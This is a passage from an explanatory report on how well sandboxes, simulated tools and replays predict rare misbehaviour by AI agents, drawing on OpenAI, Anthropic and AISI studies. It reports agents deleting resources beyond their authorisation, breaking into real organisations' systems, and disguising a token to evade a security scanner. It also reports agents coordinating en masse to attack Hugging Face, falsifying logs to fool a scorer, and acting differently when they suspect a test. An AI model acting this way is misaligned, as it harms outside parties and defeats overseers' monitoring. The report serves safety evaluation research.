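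Later results suggest that the good score was partly due to the judge. When OpenAI simulated runs of GPT-5.6 Sol and used that stronger model as the judge, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 42% of the time. Other parts of the setup had also changed, so the judge may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a score near 50% shows only that a particular judge couldn't tell the runs apart.

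A convincing response can also be false. Suppose the billing agent asks whether last night's backup succeeded, which nobody asked in the original run. The simulator might reply that the backup succeeded when it actually failed. A judge would have no reason to object, because most backups succeed. The agent would act on the wrong information, and the test could show a recoverable deletion where the real one would be permanent, or the reverse.

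This problem is worst for rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. A rare failure often involves such a path, so the simulator has to invent the most during the failures the tester is looking for. These moments would barely affect the realism score, which is an average over ordinary work.

A single simulated response can determine whether a failure appears in a rerun. During real use at OpenAI, an employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which OpenAI calls 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later admitted that unsaved work might be lost. If a simulator had invented three machines with the right names, this failure would not have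 appeared.

### What the agent simulations have found

The simulated tools have still produced useful forecasts for more common misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 continued its own Codex records with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as in real use ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI).

For GPT-5.5 and later models, OpenAI rated misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The GPT-5.5 system card reports a level 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 120,000 records would contain about 12 cases, though chance could easily make that number 7 or 18. With a sample of this size, testers could detect a doubling of the rate, but probably not an increase of a third.

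The simulation showed more level 3 actions with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when employees used GPT-5.6 Sol for real work. This is the best evidence so far that the method can forecast serious misbehaviour by agents, although it is a single comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

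All of these counts depend on a monitor, a language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In a test on 21 real records, each rated ten times, the monitor recognised 97.6% of known level 3 cases. But when OpenAI removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from its instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of such cases as level 3, though it still rated 95% of them at least level 2. A new kind of failure could therefore appear less than half as often as it occurs. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects, though Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests.

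### Using public conversations instead

Only the developer has access to private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection could replace the private conversations. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share what they wrote. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

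The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

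Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. They found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the real rate, although the conversations were written years before that model existed. But the forecasts were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these six about 37 times those for the other kinds. That figure can't use the same measure as their average error of 3.6 times for misaligned behaviour in general, because these six make up most of that group. It is still plausible that the forecasts are worse for these six, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and WildChat has almost nothing that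 resembles a ten-hour job with tools.

An outside tester of agents would need a public collection of long runs, including the files and tool responses at each step. Companies would have good reasons not to publish such records, which can contain their code, passwords and customers' data.

### Prefixes that another model wrote

Forecasts of this kind place the new model in situations that an older model created. Suppose the old billing agent always asked the engineer before touching customer data. The saved records contain the engineer's warnings, and the new model reads them and leaves the data alone. In real use, the new model might never ask and so never receive a warning, in which case the forecast would understate the risk. A forecast can also overstate the risk if the old agent caused problems that the new one would have avoided.

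The mismatch can grow with every step. Suppose the new model has a 2% chance at each step of taking the job in a different direction. The chance that it would still be on the old model's path is 94% after three replies in a chat, but only 0.2% after 311 steps of the billing job. Reweighting the records by importance sampling would help little, because the weights become unreliable over hundreds of steps.

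Some situations will be missing from the old records. OpenAI's speedrun agent kept working to get past the restrictions at a point where earlier models had given up, so the earlier models' records couldn't contain what an agent does after that point.

To answer the objection, Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rate of each behaviour in three settings: continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, continuing its own, and in real use. The gap between the first two shows the effect of the older model's prefixes, and the gap between the last two shows how far the simulation differs from the real system. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves users, which they have since changed.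 Rates also often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, so using the most recent conversations might reduce the remaining error.

For chat, this is a good answer. It compares the two sources of error directly, and the prefixes had a modest effect even on the worst forecasts. But it covers one pair of similar models, and behaviours that mostly occur between a few and a few hundred times per 100,000 replies. The researchers warn against treating it as evidence about models with substantially new abilities.

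The evidence is much weaker for long agent runs, because the measurement used ChatGPT conversations in which the new model wrote only one reply. The team reports that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its estimates in early experiments, but that is little evidence about a prefix of 300 tool calls. OpenAI could test this with data it already has, by having GPT-5.6 Sol continue its own Codex records and GPT-5.5's, then checking whether the difference in misbehaviour grows with the length of the prefix.

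OpenAI partly solved this problem for Codex by starting its simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from a mix of records, some from the previous model and some from an unfinished version of the new one. The unfinished version's records should be much closer to what the final model would do. But they exist only because employees had let that version work on real systems, where any rare failure would have done real damage.

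## How closely can a sandbox stand in for the real world?

A sandbox for the billing job would need a copied database, a simulated engineer and an imitation of the payment provider. How well the failure rate in the sandbox predicts the rate on the live system depends on how closely the sandbox matches that system.

A sandbox can be accurate in some respects and inaccurate in others. Any inaccuracy can hide a real failure or create a false one, as these examples from the billing job show.

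| Part of fidelity | A failure that disappears | A failure that appears falsely |
|---|---|---|
| System state and history | The sandbox lacks the old table with the misleading name, so the agent never deletes it. | The sandbox lacks the backups, so a recoverable deletion looks permanent. |
| Behaviour of services | The real payment provider sometimes sends a refund but reports an error, and the agent pays again. The imitation never does this. | The imitation accepts 5,000 mistaken refunds. The real provider would have blocked them after ten. |
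| People and other agents | The real engineer gives vague answers. The simulated one is always clear. | The simulated engineer approves a deletion that the real one would have refused. |
| Passage of time | The agent schedules a job that will charge customers twice at midnight, but the test ends at six. | The sandbox's clock is a year slow, so the agent deletes new invoices as wrongly dated. |
| Real stakes | The agent takes extra care because it suspects that testers are watching. | The agent is careless because it assumes that the customers are invented. |

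### What a detailed sandbox leaves out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research computers, and AISI didn't plant a route for it to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

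The two models succeeded in all 23 of their combined runs, so luck is a minor concern. If they are equally good, their true success rate is above 88%, with 95% confidence. But a mistake in the network's set-up let both models start further inside it than AISI intended, so the result applies to an attacker who has already got past the outer defences. More runs on the same network would have made the estimate more precise, but would not have shown how often the models succeed from the intended starting point.

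AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well on virtual machines that run inside other virtual machines, so the sandboxing itself made the simulation less realistic. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. Some of these differences probably made the task harder than a real attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

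Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which would have given a real security team almost two days to notice the attack and respond. AISI had also noted earlier that its ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts. Without a penalty, an agent has no reason to avoid alerts, so such a test can't show how cautious it would be against real defenders.

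In a test by Anthropic, an agent was working on a hacking exercise as intended until its target shut down, because someone had configured the machine to run for only 24 hours. The agent went looking for the missing machine and ended up breaking into other companies' systems. If the test had stopped just before the shutdown, it would have recorded nothing unusual.

### Running the tools or imitating them

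In an executable sandbox, the agent's commands run on real programs inside a container or virtual machine. If the agent deletes a table, every later query reflects the deletion. Such a sandbox is least reliable when the agent tries to use something that the testers didn't build.

The alternative is to have a language model imitate the tools. ToolEmu (2023), an early example, used GPT-4 so that testers could try out agents without building each tool first. The agent's commands don't run, so they can't damage anything. But the imitating model can contradict itself. It might report at step 312 that the customer table is gone, then list the table's rows at step 330. The agent could reasonably conclude that the table had been restored from a backup, or that it was being tested.

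OpenAI's simulated tools, which Williams and colleagues compared with real ones, combine the two approaches. Anthropic has also used Claude to simulate tools when continuing saved runs, and warns that this can make the agent's behaviour unrepresentative.

Executable sandboxes can also reveal who built them. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows it is running on a safety institute's computer has good reason to suspect a test. An agent may also be able to escape the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

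### Why more runs don't correct for evaluation awareness

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the failure rate that a tester measures is a mixture of two rates:

measured rate = *q* × *p*(test) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(real),

where *q* is the share of runs that the model takes to be tests, *p*(test) is its failure rate in those runs, and *p*(real) is its failure rate in the others. Real use follows the same formula with a different *q*.

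Suppose an agent deletes data without permission in 1 in 10,000 jobs that it believes are real, but in only 1 in a million that it believes are tests. Suppose also that it believes 99% of sandbox runs and 5% of real jobs are tests. In OpenAI's comparison, a copy of GPT-5.2 judged close to these shares of traditional tests and real conversations to be tests. The agent would then delete data in about 1 in 500,000 sandbox runs and 1 in 10,500 real jobs. Running the sandbox 50 million times would produce about 100 deletions, enough to reduce the typical random error to 10%, but the estimated rate would still be almost 50 times lower than the rate in real jobs.

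A sandbox can also exaggerate the risk, because an agent may be more willing to attack a computer or delete a file when it believes that nobody will be hurt. If the tester doesn't know which effect is stronger, the measured rate isn't a reliable upper or lower bound on the real rate.

A tester cannot rule out test awareness by keeping only the runs in which the model never mentions a test, because a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing. Those runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter or simpler. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what it can infer from its alignment results about the model's behaviour outside the tests.

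### When real systems look like a test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the opposite error, in which models treated real systems as part of a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises, built by the test maker Irregular, in which the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

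Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It later found a seventh run, from January 2026. The runs involved four models:

- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs, failed to reach its goal on the assigned target and found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In one run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
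- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used stolen login details to enter a security company's database. It had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but decided that it was in a simulation.
- **An internal research model** ran checks, concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet and broke into several outside systems. When it recognised a real company's name, it stopped.
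- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine, and it tried to give up seven more times.

OpenAI's models had a similar accident on 29 July in another misconfigured test by Irregular. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, they attacked a real website, wrongly believing they were still in the test.

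In its July report, Anthropic attributed its own incidents mainly to the faulty set-up and the models' false beliefs. After investigating further, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each command from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it carry on.

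These results make *q* very hard to measure, because a model's statements about its situation can depend on who is asking. When Anthropic interrupted the saved run to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note.

Anthropic also measured how signs of reality affect behaviour by editing the saved records of the runs and having the same model continue from them.

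| Situation | Edit to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research model, after seeing the real company's name | None | Stops in 5.5% of continuations |
| | Company made to look fictitious | Stops in 0% |
| | Model's reasoning starts by asserting that the situation is real | Stops in 100% |
| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | None | Acts on the company's systems in 69% |
| | Added evidence that the business is real | Acts in 67% |
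| | Added notice that access is not permitted | Acts in 23%, almost always only reading |
| | Added instruction forbidding access | Acts in 0% |

Giving the company a fictitious name removed the small chance that the research model would stop its attack. Testers routinely use invented companies, so a sandbox could exaggerate how often this model carries on with an attack. Opus 4.7's behavior changed in response to signs about permission, but not signs that the company was real. A tester who made the company more lifelike but left out an ordinary access warning would therefore have omitted the detail that affected Opus 4.7's behavior.

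Mythos 5 responded in a third way. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just as the model was about to commit to its plan, raised the share of continuations in which it noted that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the site was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there, and in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated site to use instead. Because the three models responded differently, no single correction factor could convert a sandbox rate into a real-world one.

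Anthropic later rebuilt the situation as a full simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement when it was false, and a simulation can't show whether the newer models would make that mistake too.

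### The AI Security Institute's two tests

AISI ran one test in 2026 with live internet access and another entirely in simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the live test, which compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

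In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the volunteer whose approval the change needed. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI still can't say when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought they were part of a fictional exercise.

Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

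AISI published the results of the simulated test in September. The test looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems.

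Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A human supervisor would probably have refused, and Astra might then have stopped, so some of the 29.2% could be due to the lack of a supervisor. But an agent in real use may also get an automatic reply if it asks for permission outside working hours.

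Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of live runs, compared with 29.2% for Astra, but the live figure combines very different models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten live runs with such actions, out of 43 that it made. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35, and the remaining five models for none. The difference between the two rates is therefore not enough to conclude that simulation makes models behave worse.

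GPT-5.6 Sol's live and simulated rates can't be meaningfully compared either. Its rate was 6.3% in the simulation and 2.9% in the live test, but the live rate comes from one case in 35 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 15%. The live figure also includes any unsanctioned action on the internet, while the simulated one includes only completed attacks. None of the serious live attempts succeeded, so the live count of completed attacks would probably have been zero.

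The live runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. The tasks also differed, since AISI based the simulated test on earlier incidents, while the live test was a routine measurement of ability. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its September results. To measure how simulation affects the failure rate, AISI would have to give the same models the same tasks in both settings and count the same outcome, and the live runs would again put real people at risk.

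### What realism costs

A live connection improves fidelity in several ways at once, because the websites, people and consequences are real. But the 100 or so failures needed for a typical error of 10% would then be real incidents too. If the failure harms other people, a live test precise enough to be useful would usually cause unacceptable damage.

AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled safeguards attacked real targets. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitors that can block an action during a run. It ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

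A useful compromise between full access and none is to let the agent download files from approved sites, block it from posting anything, and count each blocked attempt as a failure. Testers can then record attempted attacks without anyone being harmed. However, the test ends where a real person would have replied, so it can't show whether the agent would have accepted a refusal or invented a new identity to continue. The block also gives the agent a clue that someone is controlling the environment. If the block fails, as Irregular's isolation did, the agent can affect the real world without the testers knowing.

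### How much of the gap can close

Many of the errors described above were ordinary mistakes that engineers can fix, such as a badly configured network, an exit command that didn't work and instructions that made a task look impossible. Sandboxes are also improving quickly. In April 2026, AISI was still testing models on a small, weakly defended range called The Last Ones. Zero Energy has much stronger security, and the next version will test agents from starting positions both outside and inside the network. Anthropic's standard tests before release now include a hacking exercise that combines signs of simulation with signs of reality and has no permitted solution, a combination it had never tested before.

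A sandbox only has to match the real-world details that affect the agent's behaviour, and there may be few of these for a coding job without outside contacts. AISI's simulation produced the same kind of attack that AISI had seen on the live internet, which is good evidence that sandboxes can reproduce a failure once testers know what to look for.

Nobody has that knowledge about a failure that has never happened. Before the incidents, nobody at Anthropic had a reason to simulate a target that disappears after 24 hours or a real company with the same name as a fictional one. AISI calls the search for failures that earlier models never showed an "urgent and open technical question". A more detailed sandbox is more likely to happen to include the right circumstances, but each run costs more. The median Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 300,000 of them would cost about $50 million.

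More capable agents will also be better at examining their surroundings. Anthropic's research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it wasn't, partly because one reply seemed too fast. If real systems can look fake to a model, testers can't expect a more realistic sandbox to remove every suspicion.

Developers can estimate part of the gap by comparing how often an agent makes common mistakes in the sandbox and in ordinary use. If it misreads instructions in 2% of sandbox jobs and 6% of real ones, the sandbox is missing something important. Similar rates would be a reason to trust the sandbox on failures that arise from the same mistakes. They would be weak evidence about failures that depend on a person's unusual reply or on the agent's belief that nobody is watching, because those circumstances may hardly affect the common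 mistakes.

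## What happened when investigators tried to reconstruct real failures?

In 2026, OpenAI recreated several situations in which one of its models had misbehaved, to see whether new safeguards would prevent the misbehavior. Later that summer, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, outside investigators had a huge number of records to read but couldn't run the main model.

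### Replaying a long-running model's failures

The first case involved the long-running model that published its NanoGPT result on GitHub and had already disproved a conjecture by Erdős. During a limited internal trial, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. In one run, it found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them from the server behind the test. A security scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the token. It wrote, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

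OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations. It had found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory so far and can pause the session. Checking one action at a time wasn't enough because each step in a run like this can look acceptable on its own.

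OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations also made it safer in real use. That is some evidence that the evaluations measure the right thing, though OpenAI gives no figures. The evidence is weaker for failures unlike any that employees had already seen.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved and ran it in them again with the new safeguards. OpenAI calls this a replay, but the model chose its actions afresh, so these were statistical reruns. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

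At least one of the missed actions may have been harmless only by luck. The model's commands had stopped responding, so it tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the shutdown command timed out and never ran. If OpenAI's rating took the timeout into account, a replay in which the command ran might have received a higher rating.

OpenAI published no rates. It didn't give the number of environments, the number of replays in each or the share of misaligned actions that the safeguards caught. It also didn't say whether the replays used the original model or the retrained one, so it is hard to judge how much of any improvement came from the monitor.

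### When the failure doesn't come back

OpenAI cautions that the model might not repeat the same misaligned action in every replay, "due to randomness and imperfection in reconstructing the environment". If the failure doesn't recur, the model may have improved, but it may also have acted differently by chance, or the rebuilt environment may lack whatever triggered the failure.

A few replays without a failure can't distinguish between these explanations. Even ten rule out only failure rates above 26% in the rebuilt environment, with 95% confidence. If that environment lacks the trigger, we learn nothing from them about the original one.

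Choosing environments because something went wrong there can also make a useless fix look successful. Suppose employees give the model 1,000 similar jobs, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in a particular failure, so about five fail. If the company changes nothing and replays those five jobs once each, there is a 97.5% chance that none of them will fail that way again. To tell whether a safeguard helped, the company would have to replay the same jobs many times with both the old safeguards and the new ones.

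A failure that recurs is much more informative. If the model misbehaves in four of the five replays, something about those jobs must make the failure likely, and the company can change one detail at a time to find out what.

When the model behaves well in a replay, the monitor also has nothing to catch. A developer can avoid this problem by running the monitor on the original record, which contains the misaligned action. This shows whether the monitor would have raised an alarm, but only a new run can show how the model would have reacted. That reaction can matter as much as the action that triggered the safeguard, since the model that disguised its token had just been blocked.

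### How 1,200 isolated agents came to act together

The second case began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and let many of them run for several days. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw didn't give access to the secret.

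The sandboxes all used the same internal service for installing software. An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages there, and others found them and replied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They soon worked out how to calculate the secrets without using the flaws. OpenAI hadn't set up an automated scorer to read the records of their runs and reject such answers, but the agents believed there was one, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

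About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents. This makes it a path-dependent failure, but the history that led to it was spread across hundreds of runs.

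### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 working years.

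The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. Some of the analysts' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent than it was.

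The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by giving a sample of the transcripts to a model from another company, but that would have required OpenAI to share confidential records with a competitor.

The investigators' findings also depended on which transcripts they had. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. A later check showed that these contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators discovered only then that agents had falsified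 some of the records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

Even the larger set leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never found the message board. Without their records, the investigators couldn't count how often an agent with an impossible task gave up, or looked for a way out of its sandbox and didn't find one. They could describe what the group did, but they couldn't calculate how likely any one agent was to start something similar.

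### Missing and falsified records

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and having an AI analyst search for the agent that wrote each one. The analyst found the exact action behind 93 messages. For six others, it found the likely author but not the action, and it couldn't trace the last one. The investigators concluded that they had transcripts from nearly all the agents involved and a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board.

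Some of the gaps arose when an agent's container went back to an earlier state, which erased recent events from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent found messages on the board that it couldn't remember sending. Other transcripts stopped too early, in one case probably more than three hours before the agent's last message.

If the gaps were random, a single important event would have had about a one in ten chance of falling into one, but they may not be random. There is weak evidence that agents caused some of the resets by tampering with their own systems. If so, the records are most likely to be missing where agents did something unusual.

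The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which investigators need to tell whether one agent's message could have influenced another agent's decision. They estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had checked a clock. In about 139,000 comparisons with known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Errors were largest near the beginning and end of transcripts and in stretches where the agent rarely saw the time.

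At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that an agent had deliberately falsified, so the record didn't match what the agent's commands had done. The agents were trying to fool a scorer they imagined, and almost never wrote about deceiving people. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but their search would have missed a sufficiently good forgery.

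OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to contradict the finding that agents had altered the transcripts OpenAI gave to the investigators. The two teams may be describing different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

The agents saw the same false results that appear in the transcripts, so the transcripts accurately record what the models read, and a tester could still use them for prefix resampling. But an environment rebuilt from them would include events that never happened.

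### Why the investigators couldn't ask the model again

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. By the time the investigators arrived, OpenAI had shut the model down, encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution after the model had led a break-in, but it ruled out the easiest kind of rerun. Although the investigators had the model's exact words at each decision, they could not sample what else it might have done.

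When Anthropic investigated its own incidents, it could edit a saved record and count how often the same model went ahead. Wijk and colleagues had to infer motives from what the agents wrote. An AI analyst classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Even if the classifications are all correct, they don't show that the agents would have stayed out of the attack if they had known nothing was reading their transcripts. OpenAI could test this by adding that information to the saved records and sampling the next actions.

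The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could use freely. They could have resampled its decisions to join the attack, but they don't report doing so. The results might not have applied to the research model, because OpenAI had trained that model to be especially persistent.

### Why the whole group has to be rerun

If OpenAI restarted one of the 700 attackers alone, with the same model and the same impossible task, the agent probably wouldn't attack Hugging Face, because it would find no message board. Each agent's actions depended on what the others had written. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. A second agent confirmed that it worked, and hundreds of others dropped their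 own projects to join. Among the agents already using the board, participation rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A tester could give the restarted agent a recording of the board, but the recorded agents couldn't answer a new question. They would also attack even if the restarted agent advised them against it. In the original run, one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. A small change in that agent's behaviour could have changed what hundreds of others did.

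Rare failures can also spread when agents communicate. Even if each agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a way to break into an outside system, a single discovery could lead to many break-ins if every agent that hears of it uses it.

| Test | Chance of at least one discovery | Average number of agents that break in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 agents that can't communicate | 70% | 1.2 |
| 50 agents that can communicate | 5% | 2.4 |
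| 1,200 agents that can communicate | 70% | 839 |

Testing agents in isolation would correctly measure the 1 in 1,000 chance but would not show that most of a large group might break in together. Testing a small group would usually find nothing. The tester therefore has to run groups about as large as those in real use. Each group counts as one observation however many agents it contains, so the 700 attackers in July count as a single incident.

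At the illustrative price of $20 per agent, a group run of 20,000 agents costs $400,000, about the value of the investigators' credits. If such an attack occurs in one in 100 group runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would cost $120 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because many of the agents worked for days. The tester would also need a copy of the shared software service and a convincing imitation of Hugging Face, with the flaws and exposed credentials that existed in July.

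### An accidental rerun

One part of the incident, the communication between agents, happened again. In June, agents taking the same test had already used the software service as a message board and gained administrator control of it. Their activity overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy without the old messages, closed several of the weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found a different way to leave messages and were using it.

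This was an unplanned statistical rerun in a cleaned environment. It suggests that the communication was not a chance event, since two message boards appeared independently that day, about five hours apart. But the rerun reset the environment and not the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during a period when agents were already using such boards, and it later found that training had rewarded this kind of communication in rare cases. The model may therefore have learned the behavior before the rerun.

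We can learn much less from the repetition about the attack on Hugging Face, which also required exposed credentials, a flaw in the company's servers and enough agents to exploit both. Nobody knows how often these conditions would occur together.

### What OpenAI repeated afterwards

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes repeating or rechecking parts of the incident, but it doesn't describe any rerun of the whole group.

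The software flaws were the easiest part to reproduce. OpenAI worked with JFrog, which makes the software service, to trigger the flaws again and confirm that the repairs worked. Engineers could do this without any agents.

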